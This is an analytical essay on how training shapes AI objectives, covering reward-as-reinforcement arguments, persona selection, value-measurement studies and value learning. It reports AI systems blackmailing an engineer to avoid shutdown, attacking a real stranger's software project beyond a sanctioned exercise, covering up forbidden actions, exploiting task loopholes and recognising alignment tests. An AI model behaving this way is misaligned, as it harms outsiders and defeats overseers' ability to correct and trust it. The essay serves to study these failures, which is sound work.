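The researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand reward when they think of it as the thing an agent wants. Reward is what training uses to change the agent. In one of the simplest learning algorithms, the change after each action is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The last term is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The reward R is only a multiplier. Ten points make the rightward moves that led to the coin more likely, but the equation has no term for why the points were given.

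Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Eventually the robot may learn that the button affects its training. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons, but it has no reason to want that. An intelligent robot that wanted to clear away trash might avoid the button, because if it became a button presser it would clear away less trash.

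According to some theorems, reinforcement learning ends with a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on real agents, because they assume that the agent explores every option. A robot that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually travel across the world to get it.

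A common reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot earns points only in one place, and the only red object is there, training also selects for reaching red objects.

This argument is some reason to worry less about Cohen and colleagues' idealized agent, which seizes control of its reward, because training may produce an agent that never thinks about its reward at all. Even a badly chosen score might produce a decent agent if decent behavior earned points in practice. For the same reason, a perfect score doesn't guarantee a good agent. An agent rewarded only when people are truly better off might end up wanting something that merely accompanied that improvement.

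Turner concludes that researchers should ask which ways of thinking each reward strengthens, and stop looking for a score that would be safe to maximize. That goes a little too far, because the score still matters a great deal. Rewarding successful lies will strengthen lying, whatever objective the agent ends up with.

Turner restricts the argument to algorithms that adjust the agent's choices directly, and it is less convincing for agents that plan by predicting their future reward. Turner has since said that agents are more likely to pursue reward directly than the essay allowed. Language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on tasks with loopholes is a partial example of an agent pursuing reward, since it did so only within the task it was working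 on.

### What evolution did with its score

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that training will give AI systems goals nobody intended. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes. The people it produced like sweet food and sex, which used to go along with having descendants, but they don't want to pass on as many copies of their genes as possible. Once people were clever enough to change their surroundings, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

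Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. As Carlsmith summarizes their argument, training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high-scoring behavior, and those drives will lead to catastrophe when the AI becomes much more powerful or meets very different conditions. With so many preferences, they write, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy, including some that people need.

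*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes fun of this way of arguing. The pessimist promises empirical evidence and then brings up human evolution, and the optimist says she had been expecting evidence about AI. Her complaint is fair if the analogy is the only evidence, but CoinRun is evidence about AI, and it shows the same kind of gap on a small scale.

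Turner uses the same evolutionary history to argue that agents trained on reward will probably not want reward, because humans don't want genetic fitness. So evolution is good evidence that an agent's goal can differ from the objective it was scored on, but much weaker evidence of how strange that goal will be.

Carlsmith points out one reason to expect AI motives to be less strange. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because none of them had the concept. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are from human writing, before developers start rewarding it for being honest or helpful. These concepts are therefore more likely, though not certain, to shape its motives.

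Quintin Pope argued in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that the better comparison is how each person comes to value things during a lifetime. He thinks this process isn't very complicated and resembles deep learning in its basic principles. If so, developers might be able to guide a similar process in an AI. But babies are born with reactions to pain, food and faces, and nobody knows how much of a decent adult's character depends on them.

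### Breeding for docility

Christiano thinks natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for AI training, because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. If breeders had selected people for friendliness and for accepting correction, he thinks people would probably be friendly and accept correction across the range of things humans now do. If the smartest of these friendly people kept running the program carefully, he thinks it might not fail until it produced people with abilities far beyond ours.

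Part of his reasoning is that docility is an easier target than a precise and complicated goal. A breeder who wants calm dogs doesn't need to give them a theory of human welfare. Unlike evolution, breeders can also test for the failures they fear. They can find out whether a dog is calm only when it's well fed by testing it hungry. AI developers can likewise create situations, such as moving the coin, in which a good goal and a bad one lead to different behavior. They can also check how a model behaves when it seems that nobody is watching.

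The analogy weakens as the animals become cleverer than the breeder. A dog doesn't know what the breeder is selecting for, but a capable AI might, and it could act docile for as long as that served its purposes. The breeder also never has to find out what a dog would do with power over people. A trait that appears only when the animal has that power won't show up in ordinary tests, so selection won't remove it.

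Christiano's own claim allows for this, since he expects the method to break down eventually. His analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks evolution shows that training must fail. It also sets a demanding standard, because careful breeding means stopping when something looks wrong, and companies in a race may not want to stop. (His warning in November 2026 about a possible AI takeover suggests that he doesn't find the current program very careful.)

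### Safe motives that are not human

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published his essay on the book, thinks the motives of AI systems may well stay strange, but he doubts that this must lead to disaster. Strange motives would be disastrous in an AI that shaped the whole future according to its own goals, since small errors might then ruin everything. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist shutdown.

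Such an AI needs motives that apply to actions more than to long-term results. In Carlsmith's example, an agent that follows a rule against lying won't lie now, even if it knows that it will tell five lies later as a result. An agent that wants to minimize lies might tell the one lie to prevent the five. Similarly, an AI could accept being shut down because its instructions say to, even though it won't follow any instructions afterward.

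It might not matter much if an AI's idea of a lie or an instruction were slightly odd. Many image classifiers are reliable enough for practical use even though they rely on patterns that people can't see. Carlsmith thinks strange motives could also be good enough if they lead to safe choices in the situations the AI actually encounters.

He also disputes the book's inference that an AI with one open-ended drive would attempt a takeover. Whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how much it wants what power would bring, but also on how satisfied it is without power, how strongly it objects to the necessary means and how bad it would be to fail. To him, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. That may be true of a vastly superior system but needn't be true of the less advanced ones that could help with safety research.

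Customers will want AI systems that pursue ambitious results over months or years. An agent told to make money without breaking the law has a goal and a rule that gets in the way of it. A capable agent will look for plans that the rule doesn't quite forbid, and some of these may be nearly as harmful as the plans it forbids. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem, and adds that it would also arise for an AI with perfectly human scruples, so making the motives more human wouldn't solve it.

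His answer is partly to limit what the AI can do, which makes rare errors less likely to matter. Suppose an AI turns down 999 of every 1,000 chances to do something disastrous, and that its choices are independent. If it gets 100 chances, it has about a 10 percent risk of taking at least one. With 10,000 chances, it's almost certain to take one. So the same motives could be tolerable in a closely restricted assistant but hopeless in an agent that runs a large part of the economy.

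Carlsmith is not very reassured by his own argument, because strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on them in systems smarter than people. But he thinks pessimists often use evidence unfairly, by treating each case of bad behavior in a new situation as a sign that alignment is hard without treating the many cases of good behavior as a sign that it's easier than they thought.

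### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Some of that good behavior comes from how well language models understand people. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. He read earlier writers, including Yudkowsky, as expecting that it would be very hard to build a system that made such judgments reliably and in a form developers could use. If he is right, that part of the problem turned out to be fairly easy.

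Later that year, Nora Belrose and Pope made a related argument in the essay *AI is easy to control*. They reasoned that a society's basic values can't be very complicated, because nearly everyone shares them and children learn them within a few years. They therefore expected AI systems to learn human values early, well before the systems could do anything very dangerous.

Yudkowsky and others replied that the hard part had always been making a machine care about what people value, a view its supporters summarize as "the genie knows but doesn't care." They argued that a superintelligent machine would understand human values anyway, because that understanding helps it predict people.

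The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Barnett's point was that developers now have a usable judge of outcomes, not that GPT-4 cares about anything. Such a judge is real progress because developers can use it to score an agent. But the scoring in the coin experiment was perfectly accurate, and the agent still didn't learn to pursue the coin. So developers can have a reliable way to decide what to reward and still not know what the agent will pursue.

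Early understanding might still help, as Carlsmith suggests. The CoinRun agent had to learn about coins from scratch, and going right was easier to learn. A language model already has a concept of honesty, so rewards for honest behavior might strengthen that concept quickly. But, as with Wentworth's idea of alignment by default, the rewards might instead strengthen a related concept, such as what raters approve of.

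### What a model said and what it did

One way to test whether a model's understanding guides its behavior is to observe what it does in a situation and separately ask it whether doing that would be wrong. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute did this after an incident in July 2026. The institute had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in breaking into a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

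The most serious case was the one Christiano used as an example in his lecture, the attack on a software project. The maintainer had no connection to the exercise, but the model had described them as part of the simulation. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulator with no internet connection. On long tasks, a model often works from a summary of what it has done so far. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into this summary that suggested or stated that the target was a real person who wasn't involved. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the person and the limits of the exercise.

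With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking when the researchers let it continue. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued an attack that, when asked, they said would hurt somebody. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

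This strongly supports the critics' claim that understanding isn't enough. A developer who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have misjudged what it would do. But while attacking, the model often reasoned that its target was simulated, or didn't consider harm at all, so it doesn't fit the picture of a genie that clearly sees the harm and proceeds anyway. Across the models, between 11 and 57 percent of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

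Much of the reasoning that the target was simulated was also bad. For example, Mythos 5 took signs that the person used AI tools as evidence that they were an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one favored the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they lacked the training details to confirm it. If they are right, Turner's account explains how this could happen, since a reward for finishing a task would also strengthen any convenient reasoning that helped to finish it.

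The case gives less support to Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of strange drives. Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to complete its assigned task, and Carlsmith had already observed that most bad behavior in current models serves goals that people can easily recognize. The case is worse for his proposed remedy, because it depends on a firm refusal to use certain means. In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs. When it stopped short, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle.

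Newer Anthropic models attempted the final step much less often, with Mythos 5.1 doing so in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. When they held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. Their training may have given them better motives, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs. A model whose objective is to avoid harm would behave the same way as one whose objective is to pass alignment tests whenever both recognized the test, so researchers would need a test that the models don't recognize to tell them apart.

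## What training on human writing does to a model's values

Before developers start rewarding a language model, it learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including advice columns, court judgments and arguments over who behaved badly. It may have picked up some of the writers' values from this training. If it did, human judgment could anchor its objectives even in situations that nobody thought to score.

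### Predicting text by modeling people

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how this could work. Human writing is full of people, so a system that learns to predict it also learns to simulate many characters, which they call personas. One of their examples is a short story that a base model helped to write. In it, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A system can't continue that story well without some model of what David wants and what he owes a friend.

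A chatbot is one of the characters a language model can simulate. Developers give the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model predicts what the Assistant would say next. Further training makes helpful and honest replies more likely. According to the persona selection model, this training mostly teaches the language model what sort of character the Assistant is, and the chatbot's behavior follows largely from that character's traits.

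In its strictest form, the idea treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant:

P(persona | reply) ∝ P(reply | persona) · P(persona).

Suppose the model gives a 95 percent chance that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 5 percent chance that it is a saboteur. Developers then train it on a reply containing a security hole that nobody asked for. If a careful programmer would write such a reply 1 percent of the time and a saboteur 50 percent of the time, the chance that the Assistant is a saboteur rises to about 72 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security, both characters might write it equally often, and the chance would stay at 5 percent.

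Marks and colleagues think the strict form goes somewhat too far, but it fits some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In another experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 1880s.

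Evidence from inside the networks points the same way. Researchers who studied GPT-4o after training of this kind found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled its misbehavior. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found a direction in several models' internal space that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. (Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from the first stage of training may simply be easier to find and interpret than newer ones.)

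The characters a model learns from human writing include bad ones. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the thought with "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how the model's training could have rewarded it. So even if persona selection is right, it ties a model to things people have written about, which include the Terminator as well as kind nurses.

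### Absorbing values along with knowledge

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the stronger claim that a language model can't learn what people know without also absorbing what they value. Someone buying a chair might consider its price, safety, comfort, beauty, bulk and much else. With only 24 considerations, each either satisfied or not, there are about 16.8 million combinations. The paper argues that no computer could work through everything that might be relevant to a real-world decision, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem. On this view, an intelligent system needs values to direct its attention, and a language model gets them from the statistical patterns in human writing. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models.

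Training on human writing is a better reason to expect a model to learn what people consider relevant than to expect it to adopt their goals. It is possible to know what matters to someone without sharing their goals, as a con artist does with a victim.

The paper holds, however, that language models have no goals of their own, because they don't have to maintain themselves as organisms do, and that they get their goals from users' prompts. On this view, the remaining problem is to get models to apply the values they have absorbed. That may adequately describe a chatbot answering a question, but an agent that works for days on a vague instruction has to set many smaller goals, and the user's prompt won't determine all of them.

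### Whether imitating a valuer is valuing

One obvious objection is that a system can imitate someone who values honesty without valuing it. Marks and colleagues discuss a popular version of this worry, in which the network is a "shoggoth", a tentacled alien from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It plays the Assistant for reasons of its own and could stop in an unfamiliar situation. In the view at the opposite extreme, the network has no goals of its own and is more like the laws of physics in a simulated world, where only the simulated people, such as the Assistant, have goals.

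A human actor with views about pay could have Hamlet call for higher salaries. An actor who always stayed in character would be harmless, at least to the audience, because knowing Hamlet would be enough to predict the performance. For anchoring, the useful question about language models likewise seems to be whether a model keeps acting on humanlike values when the setting changes. Armstrong's test for having a goal, which looks for similar outcomes from very different starting positions, doesn't depend on whether the values are sincere.

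One experiment suggests that Claude's preferences extend beyond the character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose its task. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant calculating how to poison a city's water supply. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" with 88 percent probability and "tails" with 1 percent, a bias its base model did not have.

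That result is hard to reconcile with the view that only the Assistant has preferences, because the words were the user's. But the network might have learned only that conversations with the Assistant rarely turn to mass poisoning. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter. Outside a dialogue, trained models mostly continue text much as base models do, without any sign of an agenda, and they count this as evidence against the shoggoth view.

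### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

Researchers have also tried to measure models' values directly. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They drew on 510 outcomes in 30 categories and fitted a number u to each one, its utility, so that

P(i chosen over j) = F(uᵢ − uⱼ),

where F rises from 0 to 1 as the difference grows. This is close to how a reward model turns scores into predicted choices.

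Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. For example, a model that preferred A to B and B to C also tended to prefer A to C. Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above others.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: political policies, and lives saved, grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the choices are far from random. But utilities that reproduce one set of choices don't show why the model made them, or whether it would choose similarly among slightly different outcomes.

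### Strengthening and weakening an outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences stay consistent when an outcome gets better or worse. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used an AI model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, giving a seven-level scale. For example, the lowest level might be a country where people may criticize the government in private. At higher levels they may do so in newspapers, and then with judges to protect them. A model that prefers the middle level to saving a rare frog should also prefer the highest level to saving the frog.

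After checks removed the badly built ladders, 100 remained. The researchers compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking about each pair 20 times and switching the order half the time. A model passed on a ladder and outcome if it never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one. Across 16 models and settings, the pass rate averaged 59.5 percent and ranged from 10.1 percent for a base model to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

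Misunderstanding can't explain most of the failures. When the researchers asked models to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. They ranked free newspapers above private grumbling, but their choices didn't consistently reflect that ranking when a frog was also involved.

The test is strict, since one small dip among seven rungs is enough to fail, and the models' choices did mostly move in the right direction. Still, the failures varied by topic, so noise alone doesn't explain them. With reasoning switched on, models passed 89 percent of the time on outcomes about lives and species but only 39 percent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this reflects disagreement in the writing the models learned from, since people argue much more about religion and liberty than about whether it is good to save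 lives.

The results also gave little support to the idea that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made more difference, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model's pass rate from 25.3 to 58.2 percent. If a model's values become more coherent when it reasons, some of that coherence may come from the reasoning rather than from a ranking the model already had.

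### Whether a model works harder for what it prefers

Even a perfectly orderly ranking might not affect a model's behavior outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman therefore asked the same seven models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers chose an outcome near the top of that model's own ranking for one version of the task and one near the bottom for the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

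| What the researchers compared | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The top figure is indistinguishable from chance, and no model did reliably better on any task when working for something it preferred. The appeal to make an effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it. So the preference rankings found in *Utility Engineering* don't seem to motivate models the way a cause motivates a person who cares about it.

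The results don't show that models lack working values. Most of the promised outcomes would save lives, and a decent human writer wouldn't do worse work because the prize would save tigers instead of elephants. The models did write worse entries when winning would support harmful causes, which Zhou and Ackerman picked because developers had probably trained the models to reject them. An aversion to doing harm can apparently affect a model's work even when its finer preferences don't. The experiment also measured only writing quality, and a preference between two outcomes might matter more to an agent that has to choose between them.

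### When in training a model takes its positions

Measurements of a finished model can't show where its values came from, but Bhatia and colleagues measured models repeatedly during training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, collected five answers to each, and classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. They found that training on example answers usually does more than preference training to determine a model's positions.

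One small Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. It came close to its peak neutrality within the first 9 percent of that training. After training on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, the same base model barely became more neutral but became 15 points more supportive of immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think the results differed because the chatbot in WildChat was GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

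Later preference training sometimes had a noticeable effect. One method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points. But the earlier changes happened quickly, which fits the idea that training selects from what a model can already do. A model trained on text from both sides of the immigration debate can be trained to express either position, or neither, with a small number of examples.

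This is a mixed result for anyone who hopes that models will inherit human values from text. Training on human text gives a model the ability to express a wide range of human positions, but a fairly arbitrary choice of examples determines which of them it expresses. The study used models of three to eight billion parameters and didn't examine the first stage of training. It also measured only the stance a model takes in conversation, so a model could become neutral about immigration just by learning that chatbots don't discuss politics.

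### Comparing models with survey respondents

If models select from human positions, we might expect their values to fall among those of actual people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey participants. They asked each model 242 questions from the survey, each with 625 different descriptions of a situation, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. From the answers they calculated a score for each of ten basic values, including tradition, security, benevolence and power, which placed every model and person in the same ten-dimensional space.

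The human respondents fell into five broad types. The rarest, 10.5 percent of respondents, placed unusually high value on excitement, power and independence. In a table of leading systems, nine of the 12 closed models were closest to this type, but only one of the ten open models was. The nine included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484 units, and most models were farther than that from even the country most like them. On average, a person was 0.527 units from the center of the human population, while the closed models in the table were 0.984 units away and the open ones 0.752. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow set of values outside the range of human diversity.

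The comparison with countries is weaker evidence that the models' values are unusual than it seems. Averaging the answers of thousands of people cancels out much of what makes each of them unusual, so countries end up close together. A model is more like one person who answers the same questions many times. The average respondent is 0.527 units from the center, so many ordinary people would probably look like outsiders by the same test. Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.608, is not much farther out than the average respondent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1.505, is much farther out. The models also answered in hundreds of invented situations, some designed to put pressure on their values, while the people answered only as themselves.

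Despite these doubts, many leading models give similar answers, which lean toward novelty and independence. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, found a similar pattern without using a survey. They gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, and the models consistently favored exploration and growth over kindness and connection to others. These are human values in unusual proportions, roughly as we would expect if networks share people's concepts but weight them differently.

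Like the other studies of stated values, the survey measures a model's descriptions of itself, which can be easy to change. With a suitable prompt, Zhang and colleagues raised one small model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, though its score for tradition hardly moved. Priorities that a user can change with a sentence are a poor sign for an objective that is supposed to hold in situations the developer never saw.

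### Teaching principles and telling stories

Developers can try to shape a model's values by writing text for it to learn from. Anthropic has tried this with Claude. In one of its tests, a model reads a fictional company's emails and discovers that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of stopping this kind of behavior. The figures are averages for Claude Sonnet 4 over three tests, in which it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

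| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

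In these conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. The content of the advice mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no additional training.

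These results give some support to persona selection. A character who can explain why blackmail is wrong probably doesn't commit it, whereas several kinds of character might merely pass up an opportunity for it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude misbehaved more in one scenario when the story gave the AI another name, which would fit with Claude then playing a different character.

Researchers next trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Even so, models answered differently when asked for Claude's view on a question than when asked for their own, so they had learned a good deal about Claude's character without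 fully treating it as theirs.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results from a similar method. An earlier study had found that adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to a model's training text pushed the finished chatbot toward the behavior described. When OpenAI trained a model on that study's documents about misbehaving AIs, the model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents. This effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, where a model trained on documents about good AIs did about as well as one trained on documents about bad ones. The companies used different models, documents and later training, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

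Claude has also behaved badly outside such tests. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*, thinks researchers increasingly need to look inside models to anticipate how training will affect their alignment. This is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who had found that training on near-copies of a test didn't improve the model's performance on separate audits, and warned that their own tests couldn't rule out harmful actions in other situations. But they also said that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That presumably includes Mythos 5, which later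 attacked a stranger's software project even though it could say, when asked, that such an attack would harm someone.

A reasonable reading is that teaching a model principles can carry good behavior from one kind of fictional dilemma to another, but that going from a conversation about ethics to a long technical task is a much bigger step. The story in the blackmail test is built around a choice between right and wrong, whereas an agent that has spent hours trying to get into a network may never notice that it faces such a choice.

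### Long training on mechanically scored tasks

Developers increasingly train models on problems with verifiable rewards, such as proofs, where a checker tests only whether the proof is valid, regardless of what kind of character wrote it. This training could still have little effect on the values a model inherits from human writing. Many developers believe that it mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and Marks and colleagues argue that adapting an existing character is an easy way for a network to do well. They saw no sign that thinking in terms of characters became less useful during 2025, when such training grew greatly, though this is an impression, not a measurement.

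Other evidence suggests that a model could gradually lose the values it inherits from human writing. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without any human examples, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior that doesn't come from any human character. Marks and colleagues expect much longer training to give such behavior more opportunity to develop. It seems most likely in work where there is no human example to copy, such as running hundreds of factories directly from their sensor readings.

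They also describe a way for a model to acquire a new objective while every character it plays stays recognizably human. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to play a flatterer with one user and a provocateur with another, switching characters whenever a user starts to lose interest. None of these characters needs to want engagement, but the network would select whichever one kept the user engaged. A coding agent could likewise learn to play whichever character gets the tests to pass.

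The formula for selecting personas suggests a slower route. If a scrupulous character and a ruthless one would write the same proof, rewarding the proof favors neither. But suppose the scrupulous one completes 60 percent of some set of tasks, because it sometimes stops to ask permission, while the ruthless one completes 70 percent. Each round of rewarding success then multiplies the odds of the ruthless character by 70/60. If it began with a 1 percent chance, the two would be equally likely after about 30 rounds. Real training is not this simple, and developers mix in examples that reward scruples, but the calculation shows how a small advantage could matter over a long run even if no task had a loophole. Where there are loopholes, a character willing to cheat would have a larger advantage, and the model that Qi and colleagues trained on such tasks fits this account.

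Nobody seems to have tested directly how long values learned from text survive this kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their tasks targeted harmlessness, which should help such values survive. In OpenAI's experiment, the documents taught a bad lesson, and training in reasoning tended to erase it. In a report on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

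Researchers could test this by training one model with the documents and stories and another without them, then training both for a long time on mathematics and programming and comparing them at intervals on realistic tasks where helping the user means harming somebody else. The results may be getting harder to interpret. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers who want to know why a model avoided causing harm would have to look inside the network as well as read what it wrote.

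## Agents built to learn what people want

A model that has picked up values from human writing has no built-in reason to find out whether they are the right ones. Value learning is an attempt to supply that reason. A value learner infers what people want from the evidence it sees, rather than starting with a fixed goal, so human preferences anchor its objective by design.

### An agent unsure of its own goal

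Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each way things could turn out. LessWrong's *value learning* explains that Dewey rejected ordinary reinforcement learning because an agent can maximize its reward without achieving what people value. Dewey's agent instead considers many possible utility functions, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it learns more. It chooses the action a that maximizes

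Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and P(h | a) is the chance of that history if the agent takes action a. P(U | h) is the probability the agent would give to utility function U after that history.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can take a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. The drone's model gives equal odds to each destination being the one the customer wants. A correct delivery scores 1, and asking the customer first subtracts 0.05. The expected score is 0.5 for guessing and 0.95 for asking, so the drone asks, even though nobody programmed it to.

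The formula also takes into account what the agent will believe later, which can give it a reason to influence the answer. Suppose home deliveries fail half the time. Before subtracting any penalty for asking, a neutral question is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the drone could phrase the question so that customers always said "work", and believed that answer, it would expect a value of 1. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when some kinds of agent face this problem, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it because no answer benefits it more than another. A drone that treated the answer as evidence of what the customer already wanted would also have less reason to influence it, since an answer it had prompted would be very weak evidence.

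### A game in which only the person knows the reward

Dewey's formula leaves open how to get from evidence to probabilities. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behavior and infers the reward function that this behavior would maximize. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but a person who wanted to teach the robot might slow down, explain each step and show it where the spare coffee is.

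They therefore describe a game for two players, a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one, and only the human knows which;
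- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and is the same for both players;
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, and a discount that sets how much later rewards count.

Both players see the state and each other's actions. The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

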